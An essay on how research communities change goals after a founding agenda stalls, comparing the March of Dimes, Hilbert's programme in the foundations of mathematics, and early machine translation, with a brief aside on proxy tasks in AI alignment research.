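# How research communities redefine their goals after a flagship agenda stalls

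## Founding goals, stalls and the kinds of change that follow

Research communities often form around one ambitious goal. When that goal proves out of reach, they seldom disband. They keep their journals, laboratories and students, and turn to a smaller piece of the old goal or to a different one.

In an early example from astronomy, Johannes Kepler tried in 1596 to explain why there were six planets (the number then known) and why they lay at their particular distances from the Sun. He proposed that the five regular solids of Greek geometry fitted between the planets' spheres. Later astronomers mostly lost interest in the question rather than finding a better answer. They came to see the distances as largely an accident of how the solar system formed, and *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) classes the search for a geometrical rule behind them as a pseudo-problem, meaning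 that there is nothing to explain. Astronomers turned to the laws that govern how planets move, and it is hard to argue that this change harmed astronomy.

A community's *founding goal* is the aim its founders stated as its reason for existing. Its *working goal* is the aim that members' daily choices of problem serve. Anyone can look up the founding goal, but the working goal has to be inferred from what members publish and the work they give their students. The two can differ for years before anyone remarks on it.

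A *stall* is a period in which work on the founding goal yields little that the people who hold that goal count as progress. Stalls are hard to find in the record. In *The Challenges of Identifying Significant Epistemic Failure in Science*, Lehmann, Borggräfe and Gläser (2022) define failure as not achieving the goals of one's action, but call this an idealisation because people who see failure coming often modify their goals. Stalls are also hard to find because negative results take longer to appear in journals and, in some fields, attract fewer citations. People who share a goal may also disagree about whether they have made progress. Joseph Weber was sure that he had detected gravitational waves in the 1960s and 1970s, while other physicists thought his apparatus was far too insensitive.

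*Refocusing* is a change of working goal that members justify by what they have learned, while either keeping a tie to the founding goal or openly giving it up. *Goal drift* is a change of working goal that nobody decided on or defended, while people still use the founding goal to justify the work. The size of the change doesn't matter, so a field can refocus by abandoning its founding goal entirely or drift by a small step. Some changes fit neither term, such as when a director announces a new aim because the money ran out, having learned nothing about the old one.

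### How organisations lose and replace their goals

In a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) explains how the staff of an office can lose sight of its purpose without anyone intending it. An office needs reliable staff, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. Staff come to treat the rules as absolute and no longer connect them with any purpose. They then adapt badly to cases the rule-makers did not foresee, so the habits that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in those cases. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time on a ship under the American flag.

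Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, in which means or easier ends replace an organisation's original end. Merton thought that officials' pride in their craft was perhaps a more important cause of their resistance to change than self-interest. His point about pride applies to research better than his point about rules, because scientists have few regulations to become attached to but have methods that took them years to master. Displacement can also happen across a whole field, as in nanotechnology, where materials research took over the name of a plan for molecular machines.

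Other sociologists found this view too gloomy because a new goal may improve on the old one. Banton and Sills, in *Voluntary Associations*, credit Peter Blau with the alternative. In a 1955 book on two government agencies, Blau observed that officials whose objectives had been met or made obsolete by events looked for new ones rather than clinging to routine. *Goal succession* occurs when an organisation adopts a new goal after its old one has been reached or has become irrelevant.

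The best-known case is the American polio charity now called March of Dimes. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in January 1938 as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. When Jonas Salk began developing a vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, O'Connor realised that success would leave some 3,100 local chapters without a disease to fight.

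O'Connor decided to plan for the cause that would succeed polio, and *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how his staff searched for it. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for them, and Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. O'Connor's assistant Melvin Glasser wrote 28 criteria for judging a new cause and listed 16 urgent problems. The organization's leaders rejected geriatrics partly because O'Connor saw no clear path for research, and mental illness partly because they could not think what volunteers would do. Arthritis and birth defects looked better because both could cripple children and required rehabilitation much like that for polio.

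The Salk vaccine proved safe and effective in April 1955. In July 1958 O'Connor held a press conference in New York and presented the charity, under a shorter name, as a "flexible force" that would fight several kinds of disease at once. The new mission did not revive donations, which had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and fell for ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. Donations first rose again in 1965, after O'Connor had handed the arthritis programme to a rival charity and kept birth defects as the main cause.

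Donations started falling right after the vaccine, three years before the press conference, so the vagueness of the 1958 mission cannot explain all of this. O'Connor thought that people identified the charity with polio and gave less as polio disappeared. In *The volunteers, means and ends in a national organization*, Sills (1957) had forecast that the charity would adjust successfully, reasoning that the volunteers had already turned it into something broader than a polio fund. His book was a report of the same Columbia bureau whose help the charity had enlisted. The charity was still operating in 1967, and Banton and Sills treat the forecast as correct. It was, but it did not include the lean decade in between.

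The comparison with research has an obvious weakness, because O'Connor's organisation reached its goal and a stalled field has not. Organisations whose goals became irrelevant or unobtainable are closer parallels. The Townsend Organization campaigned during the Depression for national pensions for the aged. When the Depression ended, it turned to providing recreation for old people and supported itself through retail sales, and its membership fell sharply. The YMCA set out to improve young men spiritually as well as socially. As American society became more secular, it moved from evangelism towards athletics, admitted women and non-Protestants, and grew. Banton and Sills concede that a handful of such histories cannot establish when an organisation will adapt. These two cases at least show that survival alone is a poor measure of success, since an organisation can survive on retail sales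 while its membership falls.

### How philosophers judge a line of research

Philosophers of science have mostly asked whether the research itself was making progress. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, used the *research programme* as his unit of analysis. A research programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core* of basic claims. Researchers treat the core as beyond dispute, and anyone who gives it up leaves the programme. When observations conflict with the core, researchers change the *protective belt*, an outer layer of supporting hypotheses, and most research consists of such changes.

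Newtonian astronomy provides examples of both a good and a bad alteration. When Uranus deviated from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, which formed the hard core, and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to the predicted spot. Astronomers explained Mercury's deviation the same way, but nobody ever found the planet they proposed. A programme is *progressive* while changes to its belt yield new predictions and observation confirms at least some of them. It is *degenerating* when researchers adjust the theory only to absorb failures and predict nothing new that anyone confirms.

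Lakatos set no time limit, and he thought that only hindsight could settle which kind of programme one had been in. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that a defender of a failing programme could therefore always ask to wait a little longer. Branahl tries to close this gap with a third category, the *stagnant* programme, which is neither progressing nor at fault. It has to meet four conditions:

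1. Its own researchers regard the lack of confirmed predictions as a problem or a crisis.
2. No rival programme is doing better.
3. The obstacle lies outside the theory, in the limits of instruments, money or human intellect, and is not due to a bad theory or an ill-posed question.
4. The questions are too important to drop.

His main examples come from fundamental physics. Producing some hypothetical particles would take collision energies around a hundred billion times those of present accelerators, and the next large collider might reach ten times present energies in about forty years. A theory of such particles could be right and remain untested for centuries.

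The category seems reasonable for a case like that one. But the fourth condition is a worry, because Branahl accepts continued funding and many active researchers as signs that it holds. A field that had drifted, or had undergone the kind of displacement Merton described, would show both. The third condition is also hard to apply from inside a field, since people in a degenerating programme are likely to believe that they only need better instruments to succeed.

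Lakatos's scheme is also hard to apply here because it grades theories, and a community can change its goal without changing its theory. Some agendas, in mathematics for instance, make no empirical predictions to confirm. Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) offers a more flexible measure, with the solved problem as the unit of progress. It adds up the empirical problems that a theory solves, weighted by their importance, and subtracts the anomalies and conceptual difficulties that the theory creates. By this measure, a field can make real progress without coming near any final truth. But the result depends on the weights, so a community that swaps its hard problems for easy ones will score very well if it also decides which problems are important.

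### Changes that nobody decides on

Such a swap is sometimes healthy. Every theory leaves out some features of the world, and researchers choose which ones according to what they want to know. Astronomers before Newton ignored the masses of the planets, which they did not need for predicting positions and eclipses. Most of them also had no need to ask what held the planets in orbit, since they believed that solid spheres carried the planets round. Then observations in the 1570s and 1580s suggested that comets passed straight through the supposed spheres, and the question became urgent. As researchers solve one set of problems, their interests change, and a theory that served the old interests well starts to look inadequate. They may drop it without having shown that it failed at its original purpose.

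Nobody coordinates these shifts. Individual scientists choose their own problems, considering what their colleagues will find interesting so that they don't lose their audience. Goal drift does damage because researchers keep using the founding goal to justify work that no longer serves it. The other half of the definition, the absence of a decision, cannot be what makes drift bad if healthy sciences normally change without coordination.

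Colaço examines a smaller-scale version of this error in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*. A researcher sets out to explain one thing, ends up explaining a clearly different thing, and still presents the result as an explanation of the first. Colaço's clearest case is Georges Ungar, who claimed in the 1960s and 1970s to have transferred memories between animals. Ungar gave rodents electric shocks in the dark until they avoided the dark, then injected extracts from their brains into untrained mice, which began to avoid it too. He identified a small protein-like molecule in the extracts, named it scotophobin, and argued that it carried the memory.

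Ungar's critics were fairly willing to believe that the molecule affected behaviour, but they doubted that the mice had acquired a memory, meaning a learned association between darkness and shock. Later critics suggested a stress reaction instead. On Colaço's reading, Ungar had a possible explanation of a change in behaviour, but until his death in 1978 he presented it as an explanation of memory transfer. If he had noticed the difference, he might now be known as a pioneer in the study of signalling molecules in the brain.

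Colaço counts Ungar as not recognising the shift, even though Ungar had heard the objections, because he never addressed it in his research. By the same standard, a field can still count as drifting if a few researchers object but everyone else ignores them. Colaço recommends tracking how researchers word their target over time, asking them which of its features they would give up, and looking for evidence that would support one target and not the other. He calls his examples candidate cases and declines to guess how common the error is. His argument is about explanations, so applying it to the goals of whole communities extends it, though the structure looks much the same.

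### AI alignment research

*AI alignment* is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Those more capable systems are the source of much of the difficulty, because people cannot simply check the work of a system that outperforms them. The field contains several agendas. *Agent foundations* is mathematical and conceptual research on what a rational agent is, intended as groundwork for aligning very capable AI. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that help people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the computations inside a neural network (a program that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules) to try to explain its behaviour. Much of this work began before the systems that worried the field's founders existed, so researchers have relied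 on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks they can work on now, intended to track progress towards a goal they cannot test directly. A proxy task gives people something useful to do during a stall, but it is also the kind of means that Merton saw becoming an end in itself.

### Five facts to record for every case

Comparing a charity with a branch of mathematics or an AI agenda requires the same information about each:

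1. The founding goal as first written. Later statements of it tend to resemble whatever the community went on to do.
2. The obstacle. It may be a proof of impossibility, a failed experiment or a lack of money, and these justify very different responses. O'Connor's obstacle was success.
3. The replacement, which one should read off the work as well as the mission statement.
4. Whether anyone announced the change, and in what words at the time. The March of Dimes, in its own history, has O'Connor announcing birth defects prevention as the new mission in July 1958. Baghdady and Maddock report a much longer list from the same press conference, with arthritis, viral diseases, disorders of the nervous system and polio on it as well. The single cause came years later.
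5. What followed, over a long enough period. In 1960 O'Connor had just ended the charity's aid to polio patients and volunteers were leaving, and an observer that year would probably have called the change of mission a mistake.

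## Hilbert's programme in mathematics, 1921 to the present

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician at Göttingen, presented his programme in three lectures in Hamburg in July 1921. His former student Hermann Weyl had recently announced a crisis in the foundations of mathematics and sided with L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician who rejected much of the usual reasoning about infinite collections. Hilbert wanted to keep that reasoning and show that it was safe. Mathematicians would first write all of mathematics in a formal system, where statements are strings of symbols and a proof is a list of strings, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. They would then prove the system consistent, meaning that no such list ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Brouwer and Weyl would not have accepted a consistency proof that relied on infinite collections, so Hilbert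 allowed only methods that did not, which he called *finitary*. He hoped to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics as such once and for all", as he put it in a 1928 lecture quoted in Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*.

Hilbert put a consistency proof on his list of open problems in 1900, but the restriction to finitary methods was new in 1921. Raatikainen (2003) argues against dating the programme to 1900 because Hilbert then expected to give the proof by exhibiting a model, a structure in which the axioms hold. Zach thinks Hilbert had already rejected that approach for the real numbers.

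### What counted as finitary

Finitary arithmetic deals with numerals, which Hilbert pictured as rows of strokes. Anyone can see that two strokes followed by three make the same row as three followed by two. A general law such as 1 + n = n + 1 is also acceptable, but only as a claim about any given numeral, because "one cannot, after all, try out all numbers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* gives Hilbert's example of an acceptable existence claim. For a given prime p, "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1", where p! is the product of the numbers up to p, abbreviates a finite list of cases. "There is a prime greater than p" sets no limit on the search, so it has no finitary meaning until someone supplies one. Consistency is acceptable in form because it is a claim about any given list of formulas.

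Later in the 1920s Hilbert expanded his goal. He distinguished *real* statements, which one can check by calculation, from *ideal* ones, which involve the infinite, and wanted to show that ideal mathematics never leads to a false real statement. A stronger version of this, which logicians call *conservativity*, requires that every real statement with an ideal proof also has a finitary proof.

Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through the method Hilbert proposed. If a derivation of a contradiction uses only one ideal term, which stands for "some number with property A, if there is one", the method first replaces that term with 0 throughout, so that every line becomes plain arithmetic. If this makes an axiom false, A must fail for 0 but hold for some number found in the calculation. Replacing the term with the least number that has property A then makes all the axioms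 true. True axioms cannot lead to 0 = 1, so no such derivation exists. When many terms are nested inside one another, each correction can spoil an earlier one, so the method also needs a proof that the corrections come to an end.

Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann published a consistency proof for a version of analysis in 1924, but it contained an error. John von Neumann then gave a correct proof for a system without induction, and Ackermann devised a new procedure that he and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays believed covered arithmetic. At a congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert announced that the consistency of number theory was settled and that the proof for analysis lacked only one elementary theorem.

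### What Gödel's theorems block

Kurt Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg in September 1930. He assigned code numbers to formulas and proofs, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. He then constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If G had a proof, one could verify the proof's code number inside the system and so refute G, making the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, and G is true. The argument applies to any formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could recognise. Mathematicians can still formalise the mathematics they have, but no consistent system of this kind will settle every question.

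The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside the system. One can prove in the system that if it is consistent, then G holds. A proof of consistency inside the system would therefore yield a proof of G there, and no such proof exists. Von Neumann, who had been in the audience at Königsberg, worked this out and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it.

This blocks the second half of the founding goal, provided one can carry out all finitary reasoning inside the system. Logicians believed this was true of every finitary method used until then. Shortly afterwards, von Neumann also found a counterexample to Ackermann's new procedure. So the work had stalled before 1930 without anyone knowing, and part of the progress Hilbert had reported in Bologna was illusory.

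Craig Smorynski argued in 1977 that Gödel's first theorem alone defeats Hilbert's programme, because G is a general statement about numbers that has an ideal proof but no finitary one, so conservativity fails. Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only to show that ideal mathematics never conflicts with finitary truths. In 1928, however, Hilbert expected a consistency proof to supply finitary proofs of such general statements, which favours Smorynski's reading.

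### The escape that Hilbert's school hoped for

Gödel's 1931 paper allowed that some finitary methods might not be formalisable in the systems it covered, and Bernays wrote to him in January 1931 that he too considered this an open question. That year Hilbert proposed a new rule, a version of what logicians call the omega-rule. It lets one assert that A holds for every number if one can show by finitary means that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all correct. No mechanical procedure could identify the axioms of a system with this rule, so Gödel's theorems would not apply to it. In Lakatos's terms, Hilbert's proposal changed the programme's protective belt.

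The escape did not last, because it needed finitary methods stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports almost universal agreement since about 1934 that the finitary methods in use before Gödel all fit inside PA. Later attempts to define finitism exactly have not helped either. William Tait equated it with *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), a much weaker system in which one defines functions step by step, as one defines multiplication from addition, and uses induction only on statements without "for all" or "there is". Feferman and Strahm, in *Unfolding Finitist Arithmetic*, also arrive at PRA, or at PA if one accepts an additional rule.

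Hilbert never accepted that Gödel's work meant his proof theory could not succeed. He called that conclusion a mistake in his preface to the first volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1934), a book Bernays wrote for them both. His younger colleagues were more candid and began to discuss which extensions of the finitary standpoint they could defend.

### Gentzen's exchange

Gerhard Gentzen published a consistency proof for Peano arithmetic in 1936. He defined steps that simplify a derivation, and showed that a fully simplified derivation cannot end in a contradiction. To prove that this process always ends, he gave each derivation a measure of complexity that falls at every step.

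Ordinary numbers cannot serve as the measure, because a step that removes one complication may create many smaller ones. Zach illustrates the solution with pairs of numbers, ordered by the first number and, if those are equal, by the second. A countdown from (2, 1) can go to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1,000,000), but it must still end, because the first number can fall only twice and the second can fall only finitely many times while the first stays the same. *Ordinals* measure the lengths of such orders. The sequence of ordinary numbers has length ω, pairs have length ω², and finite sequences of any length can be arranged in an order of length ω^ω. Gentzen needed epsilon-zero, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

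Gentzen labelled the ordinals below epsilon-zero with finite strings, and one can calculate which of two labels stands for the smaller ordinal. He then assumed that no descending sequence of these ordinals goes on for ever. This can be proved in PA for the ordinals up to any point below epsilon-zero, but not for all of them at once, since the consistency of PA would follow. Gentzen had therefore replaced induction on arbitrarily complicated statements along the natural numbers with induction on very simple statements along a far longer order. He called the new principle "indisputable". Tait put the limit of finitary reasoning at ω^ω, well short of what Gentzen needed, while Gaisi Takeuti later tried to justify the full principle on finitary grounds. Someone who seriously distrusted PA would probably not find the exchange reassuring. But Gentzen was open about the assumption, and it let Ackermann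 repair Hilbert's own method in 1940.

Gentzen's successors have proved the consistency of stronger systems, using larger and larger ordinals. The logician Solomon Feferman complained in 1988 that these results mean less and less to outsiders as the notations grow more complicated, and that naming a huge ordinal reveals nothing about the principles that justify the induction. Zach also finds the philosophical basis of this work thin, but considers the mathematics important. This part of the history looks most like goal drift, because the term "a consistency proof" still suggests the reassurance Hilbert wanted, even though few people could be reassured by these proofs.

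### Kreisel's question and proof mining

Georg Kreisel, an Austrian-born logician, stopped seeking reassurance that mathematics was consistent. In the 1950s he asked what more we know when we have proved a theorem by restricted means than when we merely know it is true. For example, Euclid's proof that there is a prime above any whole number p also shows that we need not search beyond p! + 1 to find one. Many proofs in modern mathematics provide no such bound. Kreisel used Hilbert's substitution method and related tools to recover the missing bounds, and called this "unwinding" proofs.

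Proof unwinding was slow work. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) lists four theorems whose proofs were unwound over nearly forty years: a theorem of Littlewood's (1951), Artin's solution of Hilbert's seventeenth problem (1957 and 1978), the Thue–Siegel–Roth theorem in number theory (1982 and 1989), and van der Waerden's theorem in combinatorics (1987).

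Ulrich Kohlenbach later renamed the activity *proof mining* and had much more success with it, mainly in functional analysis. As *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009) explains, he and Philipp Gerhardy proved general theorems about which kinds of statement, proved in which formal systems, will yield explicit bounds. An analyst therefore knows in advance that there is a bound to extract, but extracting it still takes skill. Mathematicians do not write their proofs in formal systems, and Avigad points out in *Proof Theory* (2017) that the analyst has to choose how to model them, which requires deep knowledge of both the logic and the branch of mathematics.

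Proof mining is a clear case of refocusing that gives up the founding goal. Kreisel stated his new question openly, and a mathematician with no interest in foundations can judge whether a bound is new and useful. Sociologists might still call this goal displacement, since tools that Hilbert's school made for one purpose became the point of the work.

### Reverse mathematics and partial realizations

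Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson kept the founding goal but reduced its scope, asking how much of mathematics finitary methods can secure if they cannot secure all of it. Researchers in *reverse mathematics* look for the weakest axioms that suffice to prove a given theorem, often by deriving the axioms from the theorem. In "Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program" (1988), Simpson argued that finitary methods can secure large portions of mathematics.

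His main example is the system WKL0. Its basic axioms cover, roughly, what can be done by computation. To these it adds *weak König's lemma*, the principle that if a tree forks at most two ways at each point and has infinitely many points, it contains an infinite path. The lemma is ideal in Hilbert's sense because to follow the path, one has to know at each fork which side continues for ever, and no finite search can settle that in general. With the lemma one can prove much of ordinary analysis, including the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum, and the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool of functional analysis.

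If someone uses these theorems to prove a statement of the form "for every number x there is a number y such that A(x, y)", where a calculation can decide A for any given x and y, then the statement also has a proof in PRA. Euclid's theorem has this form, with A(x, y) meaning that y is a prime greater than x. The PRA proof defines a function f by primitive recursion and shows that A(x, f(x)) always holds, so it uses a rule for calculating y instead of the infinite path. The conversion from one proof to the other is mechanical, and one can verify in PRA that it always works, so a finitist does not have to accept it on trust.

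This success has limits. The finitary proof can be enormously longer than the original. The consistency result is also only relative, since one can prove in PRA only that WKL0 is consistent if PRA is. Some standard theorems need stronger axioms than WKL0, including the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Still, Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, calls it surprising that most of classical analysis fits in systems conservative over PA or parts of it.

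### Whether this is still Hilbert's programme

Researchers who see themselves as continuing Hilbert's programme disagree about what it has achieved. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, Simpson's *Hilbert's program and RCF* described results like the one on WKL0 as the most significant progress so far towards realizing the programme. Friedman instead singled out a proof in PRA that elementary algebra and geometry are consistent. Friedman's example is an outright finitary consistency proof, which is exactly the 1921 goal, but it covers only a small part of mathematics that does not contain the arithmetic Gödel's theorems require. The results Simpson described cover far more mathematics and meet the later goal of conservativity.

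Zach makes the broadest claim of continuity. He holds that Hilbert's fundamental aim was always to study mathematical reasoning by mathematical means, and reports that many proof theorists see themselves as still working on the programme. Hilbert's group used methods beyond the strictly finitary in the 1920s and proved things other than consistency, which supports this view. But almost any work in proof theory would satisfy so broad an aim, and Hilbert had promised to end the debate over foundations. In *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* (2021), Kripke takes the programme to have been a specific approach to proving consistency, which collapsed but left a legacy.

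Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that the programme's founding goal was always within reach. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he contends that Hilbert meant consistency as a series of claims, one for each derivation, and that Gödel's single formula is a stronger statement. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he gives a procedure for proving the claims one at a time. It measures the complexity of a derivation's formulas, defines truth for formulas up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. One can prove in Peano arithmetic that the procedure works for every derivation, but Gödel's formula does not follow.

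In *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Grobner (2026) extends the result to standard set theory but does not see it as a challenge to Gödel. He also describes a trivial procedure that passes the same formal test. If a derivation does not end in a contradiction, a calculation confirms this, and if it does, the contradiction can be used to derive anything, including the claim that the derivation does not end in one. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a genuine informal argument behind the procedure. He answers that those who side with Gödel also rely on an informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency.

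That is a fair reply, but Artemov's approach has a larger difficulty. Hilbert wanted to justify strong methods with weak ones, while Artemov uses the full strength of PA to justify PA. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that PA cannot prove, in Artemov's way, the consistency of any system that includes both PA and Gödel's formula for the consistency of PA. Gadsby calls this "a firm upper limit on Artemov's program" in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025). Set theory, which Hilbert set out to defend, is beyond that limit.

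## Artificial intelligence and machine translation, 1954 to the present

Researchers tried to build translating machines in the 1950s and machines with general intelligence soon afterwards. Their programs were disappointing, their sponsors soon grew impatient, and most of the researchers moved to narrower goals, although they had met no obstacle as definite as Gödel's theorems. Decades later, both original goals were revived by statistical methods that prominent people in both fields had dismissed.

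Machine translation is the simpler case because its goal was plain. The American mathematician Warren Weaver started much of the work in July 1949 with a memorandum to some two hundred acquaintances. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee that reviewed the field for the American government, described the aim as useful English text, "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist".

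### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed "Mi pyeryedayem mislyi posryedstvom ryechi" into a computer, and it printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The next day the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. IBM had prepared the demonstration with linguists at Georgetown University. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting stems and endings separately.

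Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents, plus three codes that determined which equivalent the program printed and where it went in the sentence. The Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its first code made the program check the second code of the next entry. In *ugla*, the next entry is the ending *-a*, whose second code, 222, selected "angle". The ending's first code then triggered another rule, which put "of" before the stem's translation, giving "of angle". People who knew no Russian had tested the rules by hand with cards before anyone programmed them.

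The demonstration included more than sixty sentences, most of them similar statements about organic chemistry ("They prepare TNT out of coal"). Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might require as many as a hundred rules. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, finds that all the press reports mentioned the limit of 250 words and six rules alongside the optimistic claims.

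### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had worked on machine translation at MIT from 1951 and organised the field's first conference. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation rose from little more than $10,000 in 1952 to about $3 million in 1958. He had just toured most of the American groups, and he thought that early success had misled them, because the many problems they had solved were only the simplest ones.

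Bar-Hillel set out his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

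Weaver had thought that the meaning of an ambiguous word should become clear if one looks at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for an intelligent reader. The reader chooses the enclosure because he knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and the story doesn't mention their sizes. Nearby words can even mislead. A program that chooses the writing instrument whenever it finds "inkstand" in the sentence will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

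Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences when a person would.

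The argument did not require such sentences to be common, and Bar-Hillel conceded that a whole article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, anyone promising translations as good as a qualified translator's would need a human editor to check the output. He also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguity that a program removed. Even after a program had cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, he expected the remaining work to take many times the effort already spent, and a few percent of it to be impossible.

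Bar-Hillel's diagnosis has held up well, since translation does sometimes depend on knowledge that is not in the text. His claim of impossibility was weaker, because it assumed that people would have to write down the facts and program the inferences. He seems to have seen a way around this. Elsewhere in the survey, he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless they could learn, and he expected the MIT group to end up studying learning machines if it held on to full automation. Yet he also dismissed the enthusiasm for linguistic statistics as a remnant of the early 1950s, and learning from statistics is what eventually worked.

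He saw two reasonable ways to go on. Researchers could keep full automation as an ideal and justify the work by what it taught them about language, or they could drop it and build something useful that relied on a human editor. He thought a group hoping to do both at once by the same methods would waste its money, which is close to a warning against goal drift. He also objected to the tempting compromise of smooth output that is right "95%" of the time, because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong.

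### ALPAC and the turn to computational linguistics

By April 1964, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, American agencies had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work. ALPAC defined machine translation as a computer producing useful text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had ever machine-translated general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group had tried to produce useful output but needed people to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human translations and cost more.

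The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another printed alternative translations side by side, so a closing sentence contained the words "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope". The sentences from 1954 were more readable than any of these translations, and the committee called such early results on simple or selected text deceptively encouraging.

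Readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output reduced these gaps to 3, 11 and 13 percent, respectively. But the Air Force was paying about $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine output, while a government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words for better human translations. That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC said its attitude might have been different if it had found a pressing need for machine translation.

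The ALPAC report recommended spending in two areas, which correspond closely to Bar-Hillel's two ways forward. One was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which sponsors should support as a science and not judge by its contribution to practical translation. The other was making human translation faster, cheaper and better. In a separate statement, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

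In *A Life of Language*, Kay (2005) recalls how the field got its name. He was a junior researcher at the RAND Corporation when a few people with inside knowledge of ALPAC's conclusions met in the office of David Hays, a member of the committee. They chose "computational linguistics" over "natural language processing", which did not sound scientific enough. This account does not fit the dates very well, because the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) says it was founded in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, two years before ALPAC first met. The scientific goal was therefore in the association's name before the crisis, alongside the practical one, which was dropped when the association became the ACL in 1968.

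Little of the money for the science arrived. Kay (1973), in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages*, reports that for almost ten years any proposal involving language and computers was likely to be refused quickly, and that nobody acted on ALPAC's positive recommendations. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American projects left and expected the report to give the subject "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The change of goal therefore had two causes. Researchers had learned that translation needed far more knowledge than six or a hundred rules could hold, which makes the change a refocusing in the sense used here, but many of them would have had to stop anyway for lack of money.

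The practical half did better, at least on a small scale. At a German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order they appeared. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 percent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg had a system that searched stored sentences for those most like the one a translator was working on.

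Systems that attempted the whole task of translation hardly improved. Wallace Sinaiko, an American researcher, had one paper translated by the Air Force's system in 1964 and by its successor in 1971. Kay relates that the successor left slightly more words untranslated, and that editors correcting its output worked more slowly than people translating from scratch.

Some researchers worked on smaller projects but kept full machine translation as their long-term goal. Kay (1997), in *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation*, first circulated in 1980, proposed a word processor with a few simple facilities for translators and suggested that gradual improvements to it might lead back to full machine translation. Johnson (1985) accepted that full automation was not yet possible but presented an English–Japanese project as a step towards it. Both papers state how the smaller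 project was connected to the original goal, so readers could later check whether the connection had held.

### Translation by statistics and by neural networks

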